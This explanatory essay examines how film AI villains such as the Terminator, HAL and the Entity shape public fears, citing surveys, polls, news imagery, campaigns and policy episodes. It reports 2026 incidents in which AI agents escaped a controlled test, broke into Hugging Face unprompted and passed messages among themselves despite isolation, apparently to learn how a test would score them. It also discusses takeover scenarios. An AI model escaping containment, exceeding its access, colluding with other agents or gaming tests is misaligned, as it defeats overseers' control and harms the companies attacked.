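Across the eight countries, 53 per cent expected AI to lead to more job losses, 52 per cent expected less privacy and 46 per cent expected weaker personal relationships. But 56 per cent expected better healthcare, a prospect the British participants had also liked. Depending on the country, only 4 to 17 per cent thought AI would be mostly bad for society, while many more thought it could turn out either way.

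The researchers also asked what feelings AI brought to mind and grouped the answers. About a third of people in Australia, Canada, the United States and France gave a worried answer, compared with 21 per cent in Brazil, 14 per cent in South Korea, 11 per cent in Nigeria and 9 per cent in India. The researchers put mentions of robots, Skynet or the Terminator in a separate "futuristic" group, because someone can mention them without being afraid. One Australian thought AI might turn out wonderfully, or might be "the beginning of the end (a la Terminator)".

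Forty per cent of respondents had learned about AI from films or television shows, and only 13 per cent from using products that contained it. The British and eight-country surveys show how people saw AI before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gave many more people direct experience of it. The countries also aren't perfectly comparable, because the online samples in Brazil, India and Nigeria were less representative of the whole population, and Indian survey panels are known for giving answers they think will please.

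### Is Japan less afraid of robots?

Kelley and colleagues did not include Japan in their study, though it is the country people cite most often to argue that stories shape fear. The usual claim is that the Japanese are less afraid of robots because they grew up with stories about friendly ones, such as Astro Boy and Doraemon.

*Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) provides a partial test, using a survey about stories of AI in war. About 500 people each in France, India, Japan and the United States took part in December 2022 and January 2023. Respondents chose which kind of story had influenced them most: AI that gives people better weapons, AI that overthrows its makers, AI that raises questions about what it means to be human, or AI that keeps people company.

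Stories about better weapons had the most influence in all four countries. Stories of an uprising came second everywhere except Japan, where they had little influence. In Japan, 34 per cent of respondents said none of the stories had influenced them. If fear of military AI depended on stories like *The Terminator*, the Japanese should not have been very worried about it.

Japan's friendly robots evidently haven't made people there comfortable with armed ones. Most of the Japanese respondents who commented in their own words were negative about AI weapons. Only one, answering a question about what the four stories leave out, thought such a weapon could be a good thing. Several objected to war itself, which Bode and colleagues connect with the country's pacifism since the Second World War.

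This leaves open how the Japanese feel about a robot in the kitchen, where the usual claim is more plausible. A person can love Astro Boy, welcome a robot into a care home and still oppose robot soldiers. Japanese respondents were also the least sure of their views. When Bode and colleagues asked whether the four kinds of story left out anything important, 43 per cent of the Japanese respondents said they didn't know. The researchers cite evidence that East Asians tend to avoid extreme answers in surveys, so comparing the strength of answers across countries could be misleading.

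The Indian responses fit poorly with the idea that frightening stories make people afraid of AI. More than a quarter of Indian respondents named popular works, mostly films such as *Robot*, *2.0* and *Ra.One*, which Bode and colleagues say echo the uprising stories told in English. Yet Indians were the most positive of the four groups about AI, including AI in war. One wrote that it would help the Indian army protect people. Some Indian answers were unusable because respondents had pasted in text from the web or apparently used AI to write them, but the optimism matches what Kelley and colleagues found three years earlier.

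Familiarity with robots, rather than stories about them, could explain a calm attitude to them in South Korea. South Koreans were much less likely than Americans to give a worried answer about AI and the most likely of any group surveyed to call it useful. Kelley and colleagues connect this with the country's robots, of which it has more for its size than any other, and with the many smart devices in its homes. The same could be true of Japan, which also has an advanced robotics industry. Familiarity doesn't remove every fear, though, because 61 per cent of South Koreans expected AI to weaken personal relationships, the highest share in the survey.

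Bode and colleagues found that fear of other people using AI for bad purposes was a common theme in the written answers, especially in the United States. They think it was common enough that researchers should treat it as a separate kind of story. They also suggest that the Terminator may have less influence than many assume. They analysed the answers by reading and sorting them, without statistical tests, and don't claim that their results apply more widely.

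### American fears in September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. No robot was involved. By the end of September, several pollsters had asked Americans what they thought of AI.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

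The 52 per cent may also have worried about agents, since the question forced a choice. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a survey of 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about people using the models to harm others. The two polls worded the question differently, but both found more concern about human misuse of AI than about AI acting on its own. Bode and colleagues' American respondents had hinted at the same order almost four years earlier.

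The incidents don't seem to have changed general opinion of AI very much. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). The poll had 1,277 respondents, and if August's was about the same size, the three-point rise could easily be chance. Neither question was about AI acting on its own, so fear of rogue agents could have grown without changing these figures.

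Americans were about as concerned about jobs as about human control of AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect the country's workers. In the CBS News survey, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about AI in other ways. Expecting job losses might make people more pessimistic about AI in general, or people who are already pessimistic might expect every kind of harm.

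In the Associated Press poll, people under 30 were more concerned about AI than people over 60, but CBS News found that views didn't closely follow age.

In films, someone usually stops the machine by destroying it or switching it off, whereas most Americans favour regulating AI. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Asked what the companies should do, 47 per cent wanted them to slow down and 30 per cent wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. However, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In the earlier British survey, 62 per cent felt unable to influence how AI develops, and some of them said neither politicians nor businesses ever listen.

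None of these polls asked whether the danger would come from robots or from software. They asked about "systems", "models" and "agents", and most people were worried even though the questions didn't mention robots. People may still have pictured robots as they answered. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job, and that he could imagine self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. He then brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it.

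## Film villains in news, campaigns and government

Ron Theusch, the truck driver, could mention *The Terminator* and leave the listener to picture it, but a news editor with a story about AI has to find an actual picture. Most AI has no appearance, and a photograph of a chatbot shows text on a screen. A film robot is much more striking, and nearly everyone recognises it.

### Robots in the news

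Pictures of military AI often show white or metallic humanoid robots that hold weapons, press nuclear buttons or march like soldiers with angry faces. AIhub's *Visuals of AI in the military domain* (2024) notes that some recall the *Terminator* films. When experts met at the United Nations in Geneva in May 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons, Reuters used an image from *The Terminator* and the Wall Street Journal used a still from *RoboCop*, according to Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014). RoboCop is an odd choice because he is the hero of his film and has a human brain.

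Pictures of robots also appear with stories that have nothing to do with robots. In *AI equals shiny humanoid robots*, AI Myths, a project that corrects misconceptions about AI, cites an article about AI for small and medium-sized businesses that was illustrated with a picture of R2-D2. The project considers such mismatches harmless in themselves and often funny.

Better Images of AI, a non-profit organisation in London, commissions artists to make alternatives to pictures of robots, which anyone can use for free. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, 2025) reports the organisation's objections that pictures of robots encourage people to compare AI with human intelligence and expect too much of it. The organisation also objects that these pictures hide the people who build AI and are responsible for it, which may feed fears of an apocalypse.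 Maggie Mustaklem, an Oxford researcher interviewed in the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, argues that no editor would put a photograph of a pear on an article about apples, but editors put robots on articles about language models.

Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues checked how common these pictures are by recording what appeared in 818 images. The images came from articles about AI in six German national newspapers and magazines, published either in 2019 or in the year after ChatGPT's release. People made up about 45 per cent of the pictured objects in both periods, and were usually the people the article was about. Robots fell from 16 to 7 per cent of the objects, while computers rose from 9 to 13 per cent.

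One image can contain several objects, so the share of images with a robot is higher. The 67 robots from the later year could have appeared in up to one image in ten, compared with almost one in four in 2019. But the papers published so many more pictures about AI after ChatGPT that the number of robots nearly doubled. A regular reader probably saw more robots than before. The robots also looked more alike, because 97 per cent were humanoid, up from 80 per cent.

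Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues found no striking mismatch between pictures and text. Robots made up only 8 per cent of the objects pictured with articles on generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. But the researchers' standard for a match is rather generous. They accept robots as suitable for articles on reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from rewards, because engineers use it in robotics, although engineers also use it to train programs that only play board games. In 2019, the only two objects pictured with articles on financial AI were robots.

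The German publications are also serious ones, read by politicians and business leaders. The researchers looked at tabloids but found too few illustrated articles about AI. They mention an automated analysis by Zhai and colleagues (2024), in which robots were the most common type of news image about AI and became more common between 2015 and 2019. That analysis doesn't list all the outlets it covered. The German percentages don't separate menacing robots from friendly ones, so they can't show how often newspaper readers see robots like the Terminator.

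### Films for the summer of 2026

When AI became alarming news in 2026, news outlets referred to film villains in words as well as pictures. On 26 July, two Associated Press film writers recommended films about AI in a list that ABC News published as *AI might be watching you* (2026). On 20 September, after a week of warnings from people inside AI companies, the American broadcaster NPR asked two of its journalists, the news presenter Scott Detrow and the science correspondent Geoff Brumfiel, which films came to mind. They answered in a conversation with the presenter Elissa Nadworny (Nadworny, Brumfiel and Detrow, in *Cineplexity*).

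The table compares the points they used each film to make. The Associated Press entries also draw on the longer copy of the list on the website of WTOP, a Washington news station.

| Film | Kind of villain | Associated Press | NPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Terminator* and its sequel | Hybrid | The world is heading inevitably for rule by AI | AI with too much power will seize control and kill people (Detrow) |
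| *2001* | Disembodied | Much of what a machine is doing stays hidden | A machine can have unintended consequences, however good its makers' intentions (Brumfiel) |
| *WarGames* | Disembodied | A computer may not know a game from a real nuclear war | Not discussed |
| *Ex Machina* | Embodied | The film is as much about the maker's ego as about the machine | Nobody can tell what the machine has been thinking (Brumfiel) |
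| *The Matrix* | Hybrid | Not on the list | AI agents might push people aside, as people have done to other species (Detrow) |

Brumfiel's use of *Ex Machina* is the most surprising, because he was explaining a software attack and the film is about a robot. He had just watched the ending again, and it reminded him of the AI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, that July. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and he found the messages they sent one another weird. The comparison works because it concerns what the robot, Ava, is thinking, which her body doesn't reveal. HAL would have suited the incident at least as well, and Brumfiel also mentioned HAL, although he called it a robot.

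Detrow had been following reports of AI taking control of drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and he thought James Cameron had already shown where that leads. But he didn't believe AI was close to seizing America's nuclear missiles, and Brumfiel doubted the world was heading for the *Terminator* scenario just yet. Like many of the students in Budapest, they used the films to talk about a danger without expecting the plot to come true.

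The Associated Press list describes Skynet, the computer system, and hardly mentions its robots, but ABC News ran the list with a photograph of Arnold Schwarzenegger posing beside a robot at the Cannes film festival in 2003. When a villain includes both a computer system and robots, an editor can emphasize either, but only the robots can be photographed.

The list is weaker evidence of reactions to the events of that July than its date suggests. It doesn't mention the Hugging Face attack, and some of it seems to be older. It quotes James Cameron as having "recently" said that he warned everyone in 1984, but links to an article from 2023. It also refers to actors striking over digital copies of themselves, which fits the Hollywood strike that year.

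### Campaigners who want a ban

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of organisations that began campaigning in April 2013 for governments to ban weapons that choose and attack their own targets. Charli Carpenter, whose surveys tested whether the campaign's name frightens people, also interviewed leading campaigners and observed their main events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016).

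Science fiction at first delayed the campaign against robotic weapons and later helped it. In 2009 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of scientists and philosophers, warned about the weapons and asked established disarmament groups for help. Carpenter reports in Good Authority that the groups refused. Journalists had been comparing robotic weapons to the Terminator since at least 2007, and the groups feared that people would dismiss the subject as fantasy or accuse them of spreading Hollywood scare stories.

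When the groups did take up the cause, they chose the term "killer robots", which sounds like something from a film. Campaigners told Carpenter that ordinary people understand it at once, but might not understand "fully autonomous weapons" as quickly. Marc Garlasco, an experienced disarmament campaigner, also told her that everyone in the room is already thinking of the films, so it is better to mention them and then move on to real weapons. He borrowed the idea from a character in *Game of Thrones* who advises people to wear insults as armour.

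The campaigners then tried to keep the Terminator out of almost everything else. Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. In papers for governments and military lawyers, they wrote about proportionality and "meaningful human control". At the 2014 Geneva meeting, Carpenter heard no campaigner mention RoboCop or the Terminator in the formal discussions. People who wanted to discredit the campaign brought them up instead. Nils Melzer, an expert from a security institute in Geneva, opened his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" rather than demonise the weapons.

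This shows how a Terminator reference can damage a campaign's credibility. If people believe that campaigners are afraid of Skynet, an opponent can dismiss them by pointing out that no weapon is about to become self-aware. But rebellion was never the campaigners' main worry. Noel Sharkey, the robotics professor who co-founded the scientists' network, argued in 2008 that robots couldn't tell fighters from civilians, as the laws of war require. A weapon could have this problem even if it obeyed every order. The Terminator does illustrate the danger of misidentifying targets, since the T-800 kills other women named Sarah Connor.

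The campaign didn't avoid science fiction as completely as Carpenter's article in Good Authority suggests. *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* cites two 2014 pieces by the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham. "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" appeared on the campaign's website, and Human Rights Watch published "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" the week before the Geneva meeting. More accurately, the campaigners used films to reach the public and avoided them with diplomats, which was sensible, although diplomats could also see the public messages.

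In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter suggests that silly comparisons to these stories can also calm an argument and remind people on opposite sides that they like the same films. She adds that the media and independent bloggers make most of the comparisons, rather than the campaigners.

### Reagan and *WarGames*

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for video games breaks into an American military computer and runs what he thinks is one. The computer controls nuclear missiles, and it nearly starts a war because it can't distinguish the game from a real one.

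President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to TWZ's *War Games, the film that inspired Reagan to take cybersecurity seriously*, which cites the Reagan Library's list of films he saw. Four days later, at a White House meeting with cabinet members and congressmen, he put down his notes and asked whether anyone else had seen it. Nobody had, so he told them the plot. This account of the meeting comes from the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, quoted in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan*.

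Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. Kaplan (2016) writes that Vessey came back a week later and told him "the problem is much worse than you think". Officials spent the following months on memos and studies, and fifteen months after his question, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of government computers.

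The screening and the directive are documented. The conversation is less certain because Kaplan published his account more than thirty years later, though he specifies who spoke and when. It is reasonable to infer that the film led to the directive, since Kaplan describes Reagan's question as setting off the studies that led to it. However, Vessey needed only a week to find an answer, which suggests that somebody in the government already knew about the problem. Reagan's question may have made the problem a higher priority without being the only reason anyone dealt with it. The subtitle of the MEL Magazine article goes much further and thanks the film's star, Matthew Broderick, for the lack of accidental nuclear wars.

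Even if *WarGames* did lead to the directive, the film's machine had little to do with it. In Kaplan's account, Reagan asked whether someone could break into the military's computers, as the teenager does in the film, not whether a computer might mistake a game for a war. The episode is good evidence that a film can prompt a president to ask a question, but not that a machine villain has influenced policy.

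### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required the leading developers to share safety test results with the government and told officials to write guidance on labelling AI-generated content. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report, describes how he prepared. His Cabinet and his science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings. He questioned technology executives, scientists and civil society groups. He also saw fake pictures of himself and his dog, and learned that a program can copy someone's voice from three seconds of audio.

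Near the end of that account, Boak and O'Brien mention that Biden relaxed one weekend at Camp David by watching *Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which the Entity sinks a submarine. Deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, who watched it with him, told them that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned" about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

Reed, who witnessed the screening, doesn't claim that the film changed the order, and his remark implies that Biden was already worried. The dates support this, since Biden was meeting civil society groups about AI in San Francisco in June 2023, before the film reached cinemas in July. Boak and O'Brien trace the order's provisions on labelling to the fake images and audio Biden had come across and to his worry that criminals would phone older people in a loved one's voice, rather than to the Entity's imitation of a friend's voice.

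Other outlets soon gave the film a larger role. On 1 November, Fortune (2023) reported that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, although it offered only Reed's remark as evidence. Fortune had also carried Boak and O'Brien's full report two days earlier. The political scientist Drezner collected similar headlines in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*. The AV Club wrote that Biden had apparently started taking AI seriously after watching the film. Entertainment Weekly wrote in its headline that he signed the order after watching it, which is true but suggests that the film led him to sign. Drezner found that none of these articles added any information about the order beyond what was in the original report.

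Drezner calls the film's influence modest at best, and suspects that fake images and voices affected Biden more while the film affected Reed more. His claims about the headlines are better supported than his claims about what either man was thinking. Nobody can rule out that the film made Biden a little more anxious or impatient, but Drezner is right that nothing in the record supports a larger claim.

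The case for influence is stronger for Reagan than for Biden, because Reagan asked his question before the studies began, while work on AI was already under way when Biden saw his film, the only one of the two with a machine as its villain.

### The House of Lords committee

In 2018, a British House of Lords committee on AI warned in its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, that popular culture's portrayal of AI is "light-years away" from the duller and more complicated reality (quoted in Hermann, 2021, *Artificial intelligence in fiction*). The committee could understand why someone who knew AI only from films and the media might imagine a humanoid robot, "with or without murderous intentions", or else a very clever disembodied voice. It wanted the public to understand AI better because AI was already widespread and often opaque.

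The committee named both of the main forms that AI takes in fiction, but it presented only the robot as a possible danger. It described a robot that might be a murderer and a disembodied voice that helps people with a range of tasks, like Siri and unlike HAL. Someone who had only these two descriptions would know to be wary of a machine with a body and might trust one without.

Hermann reports a 2019 survey in which the German Informatics Society asked a representative sample of Germans to name the best-known AIs in science fiction. The Terminator, R2-D2, the talking car KITT from *Knight Rider*, the android Data from *Star Trek*, Agent Smith and the robot Sonny from *I, Robot* topped the list. All six are embodied on screen, and neither HAL nor Skynet is among them.

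## Whether these villains mislead people about AI risk

Many people who study AI agree with the House of Lords committee that films give people a false idea of AI, but they disagree about which part is false. One complaint is that films make people afraid of robots when the danger lies in software. That complaint doesn't apply to HAL or the Entity, but they may lead people to expect a single mind that knows everything. Another complaint, which applies to all machine villains with or without bodies, is that people who are thinking about a machine takeover may neglect the harm AI is already doing.

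### Robots and the wrong danger

Some of the people most worried about advanced AI object to the Terminator as a picture of its dangers. The Future of Life Institute is a think tank that works on the risks of new technology. Its web page *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* lists three misconceptions behind news articles illustrated with an armed robot: that machines become dangerous by becoming conscious, that they become dangerous by turning evil, and that the danger comes from robots.

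The institute argues that an AI could be dangerous without consciousness, malice or a body. A driverless car can injure someone whether or not it feels anything, and people can flood an anthill to build a dam without hating ants. An AI far more intelligent than people, with goals that conflict with theirs, would need only an internet connection to cause trouble, because it could pay or trick people into doing any physical work.

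The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, commissioned a short book on the subject, *Smarter Than Us*, from the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong. MIRI's announcement, *New eBook* (2014), tells readers to "forget lumbering Terminators", because humans run the planet by being the cleverest animals, not the strongest. The book opens with a Terminator shooting its way into a university computer department to destroy a program on a laptop. Before the robot can fire the last bullet, a message appears on the screen, offering to help its master. The reader soon suspects that the laptop is more dangerous than the armed robot.

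Armstrong also tries to explain why people fear the wrong machine. He compares the Terminator to the lions, tigers and bears that frightened our ancestors, in a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *Smarter Than Us Quotes*. Mori similarly suggested that eeriness protects people from dangers at close range. Neither man tested the idea, but it would explain why a metal skeleton frightens even someone who knows it is a puppet.

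These arguments show that a dangerous AI wouldn't need a body, but films mislead people about this only if viewers think the robot is the source of the danger. Some surely do, since many people name a robot when asked about AI. But about half of the Americans Nader and colleagues surveyed said that whether AI has a body depends on the context.

In 2007 the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more general objection to using films at all, calling the mistake generalising from fictional evidence. Writers choose events because they make a good story. They also have to choose one version of the future, whereas a forecaster can give several versions different probabilities. Yet when Yudkowsky asked people to suppose that researchers had built a very intelligent AI, some would reply that this had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. People who reply this way rarely believe the film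 is a prophecy, but they treat it rather like a historical precedent.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will one day seize power from people. *The Terminator* adds at least four details: the AI controls nuclear missiles, it uses them, it builds humanoid robots, and enough people survive to fight back. If each detail has a one in five chance of being right, given the ones before it, the chance of the whole plot is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about one in 6,000. Someone who takes the film as a guide will prepare for a very unlikely war, while someone who rejects it as absurd will be right about the plot but may forget the 10 per cent chance that AI seizes power in some way.

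Yudkowsky's objection applies to HAL as much as to the T-800, because a journalist who asks whether the future will be like *2001* has also picked one story out of thousands.

### Is AI risk like *The Terminator* after all?

The best-known reply is *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, by the pseudonymous blogger skluug (2022). It responds to a podcast in which the journalist Matt Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked his colleague Kelsey Piper whether the danger was real. Piper said that the real risk didn't look much like the film, and that stories about robots that loathe humanity had damaged work on the subject. skluug would have answered yes, because the film and the serious argument share two core claims, that people may build an AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals.

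The reply is convincing about Skynet, a program that uses robots as weapons. So a critic who says the danger is software, not robots, is describing the film's plot, though many viewers remember it differently.

skluug is also right that critics misremember the motive. Piper spoke of deep loathing, and the writer Sam Harris, in a 2018 conversation with Yudkowsky, of "armies of malicious robots". Neither *The Terminator* nor *Terminator 2* says that Skynet hates anybody. It regards people as a threat, which is closer to instrumental convergence, though not a perfect example of it. The films' images suggest something nastier, however. *Terminator 2* opens with a robot crushing a human skull under its foot, and a viewer could be forgiven for taking that personally.

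The war itself is harder to defend. skluug admits that people and machines in the film are too evenly matched, and that Skynet never does anything especially clever. There would be no film if people didn't stand a chance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point in 2002 by asking when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct without warning. If an AI were far more intelligent than people, a resistance army with rifles would be little use against it. skluug reasonably concludes that the risk would then be "worse than Terminator".

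The humans also win in *The Terminator*. Kyle Reese comes from a future in which the resistance has beaten Skynet, which sent a robot into the past because it was losing. A viewer who took this seriously might think there would still be time to stop a hostile AI after it attacked. This is the film's worst mistake, because people who worry about such an AI think the only safe time to stop it is before anyone switches it on. *Terminator 2* corrects the mistake by having its heroes try to destroy the research that leads to Skynet.

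Some researchers expect a different kind of disaster. The journalist Dylan Matthews drew on the work of one of them, Paul Christiano, in a Vox article arguing that an AI disaster would be "creepier" than *The Terminator*. Christiano had written about AI systems that seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuading people. According to skluug, Christiano later agreed that the article had misunderstood him and said that controlling the military was a central example of what he meant, so even the expert cited against the comparison was thinking of armed force.

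Events in 2026 support the critics on one point, that AI can do harm without a body. Software agents broke into Hugging Face, in an attack OpenAI described in a technical report in August. But bodies still matter. AI helps steer armed drones in Ukraine, and several companies are developing humanoid robots for factories and homes. The Future of Life Institute itself lists autonomous weapons among the controversies that deserve attention. Software that can break into a computer could do more harm if that computer controls a machine that moves.

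The complaint that robot villains mislead people is therefore about half right. The famous image from *The Terminator*, a metal skeleton with a gun, makes the danger look like something a brave person could fight. It also leaves out Skynet, the program that sent the robot, so a reader who sees only the picture above a news article doesn't learn about the program. The film is less misleading because its story includes Skynet, and anyone who has seen it can follow a conversation that begins with Skynet and moves on to software.

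### One mind that knows everything

Villains without bodies come closer to the Future of Life Institute's description of a dangerous AI. The Entity works through networks and uses a human killer, as the institute says an AI might pay or manipulate people to act for it. HAL kills one astronaut with a maintenance pod and three more by turning off their life support. A viewer who had seen only these films would at least not expect a dangerous AI to be a robot.

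However, these films mislead people in their own way. They usually present AI as a single mind that speaks with one voice, sees everything, plans far ahead and has a recognisable personality. HAL, for example, is polite and proud of its record. Chion's account of the acousmêtre explains why such a character seems to know everything, but it describes how cinema affects an audience, not how computers work.

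*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on why people see minds in machines. It proposes the term "linguistic pareidolia" for one cause. Pareidolia is the habit of seeing faces in clouds. In the linguistic kind, people read fluent, responsive text and feel that someone understands them. For most of history this was a sensible inference, because only people could hold a varied conversation. Descartes thought this ability was the one reliable outward sign of thought. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now have it too, and Freire and colleagues think that knowing this may not stop people from responding as if a human mind were there.

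Decades of science fiction may have reinforced the habit of treating conversation as evidence of an inner life. In *2001*, HAL talks well and also has fears and secrets, so viewers could learn to expect the same of other machines that talk well. This could lead people to trust a chatbot too much because it sounds like a considerate colleague, or to suspect it of plotting when it has only made a mistake.

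But the habit is older than the film. Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a simple chatbot, two years before *2001* came out, and was struck by how readily people thought it understood them. Freire and colleagues don't measure how much films add to this tendency, nor, it seems, does anyone else. They also warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that every psychological description of a machine is wrong. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of a heat-seeking missile, which has a goal in the sense that it pursues a target, and is dangerous whether or not it has feelings.

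HAL's goals are therefore the most realistic thing about it. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed academics who work on AI and its future. One scientist described HAL's behaviour as an error of specification, in which the system put the outcome of the mission above the lives of the crew. This isn't quite Clarke's explanation, but an engineer could learn much more from it than from HAL's fear of death.

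Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers on whether AI could suddenly overtake human intelligence, also rates HAL above Skynet. He calls the AIs in *2001* and *Ex Machina* subtler and more rational than those in *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. HAL has no body and Ava, the AI in *Ex Machina*, has one, while the AIs in the other two films are hybrids. If he is right, the quality of the story matters more than whether the villain has a body.

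The events of 2026 seem to be the strongest evidence against the idea of a dangerous AI as a single mind. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the attack on Hugging Face and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, passing messages to one another although they were supposed to be isolated. Their main aim seemed to be to find out how a test would score them, a much smaller ambition than those of film villains. HAL, with one voice and one room full of modules, is a poor picture of hundreds of agents working together. Agent Smith is a little closer once he starts copying himself.

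Portraying an AI as a single mind also suggests that it can be switched off in one place. David Bowman can disable HAL with a screwdriver because all of HAL is in one chamber. Someone trying to stop many copies of a program on rented computers would have no such place to go, like the heroes of *Terminator 3*, who look for Skynet's core and learn that it doesn't have one. Villains without bodies are therefore a better guide to how AI could act in the world than to what AI is.

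### Present harms

The broadest complaint is that both embodied and disembodied villains distract people. While the public worries about Skynet, companies and governments can go on using AI to watch people, sort them unfairly or replace them at work.

Chubb and colleagues interviewed 25 academics online in the summer of 2020, from fields including computing, literature and education. When discussing the stories that shape public opinion, the interviewees mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL. They thought popular stories showed AI either solving every problem or destroying humanity, and that these extremes drew attention away from what the technology could do and whom it affected. One said the future was "going to be more like Google than like The Terminator". Another suggested testing any story about AI by replacing the word "AI" with "software" and seeing whether the story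 still makes sense.

Several interviewees said that many of these stories, whatever kind of villain they have, barely show the designers, programmers and operators, so the conflict is between humanity and the machine. A viewer of *The Terminator*, for example, never meets anyone who built Skynet. *Ex Machina* is an exception, because Nathan is on screen for much of the film, and so is *Colossus*. Outside fiction, an official can similarly blame the computer for a decision that the official's own department made.

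Hermann, whose article on AI in fiction quoted the House of Lords committee, agrees that films distract from surveillance, discrimination and exploitation, but she puts more of the blame on people who take them literally. She sees science fiction's robots as a dramatic device for talking about human beings, not a forecast, and thinks the trouble starts when people use them to explain real technology. This is a reasonable defence of film-makers, but it does little to prevent public misunderstanding, because people can't be expected to read *M3GAN* as a metaphor before they form an opinion about AI.

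As Chubb and colleagues acknowledge, the interviews are evidence of what experts believe about the public, not of what the public believes. Some answers count against the complaint that killer robots distract the public, because many of the same experts expected people to think first of surveillance and privacy when they thought about AI. The interviews also took place more than two years before ChatGPT. One scientist called talk of threats to jobs and to humanity "absolute nonsense" because AI could do only narrow tasks, a view that is much harder to defend now.

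A similar argument about real warnings became prominent in 2023, when AI researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people discuss risks in public, quotes an editorial in the journal Nature that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". An essay in the online magazine Flux discusses why the people making money from AI were the ones calling for attention to its most extreme dangers. One possible reason it gives is that warning about a hypothetical threat demands less of them than dealing with present harm.

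*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and so distracts from present harms. It finds a gap at each step. The talk might not have caused the investment, because ChatGPT could have caused both the talk and the investment. Even if the talk did increase investment, that wouldn't necessarily make anyone pay less attention to biased software. The argument about films has the same structure, but it needs an extra first step showing that the films made people think about extinction.

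### Testing for distraction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the central claim with three survey experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were Americans, except for 1,500 people in Britain in the second experiment. Some read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present dangers or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, or how much those outcomes would matter.

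The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. A positive number means a higher rating. Hoes and Gilardi replaced some of the questions after the first experiment and used both sets in the third.

| What people rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
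| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the numbers in the last three rows is negative, though all of them should be if the headlines distracted people. After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests, that fall narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and it didn't recur in the third, larger experiment. The only changes that clearly met the standard were the two in the first row and the rise of 0.18 in the second. So the headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently make them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing these immediate harms than existential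 ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely.

This is good evidence against a simple form of the complaint, which holds that people have a fixed amount of worry and that worrying about Skynet leaves less for other risks. It is also consistent with the British survey, in which slightly more people were concerned about being replaced by machines than about machines becoming more powerful than people.

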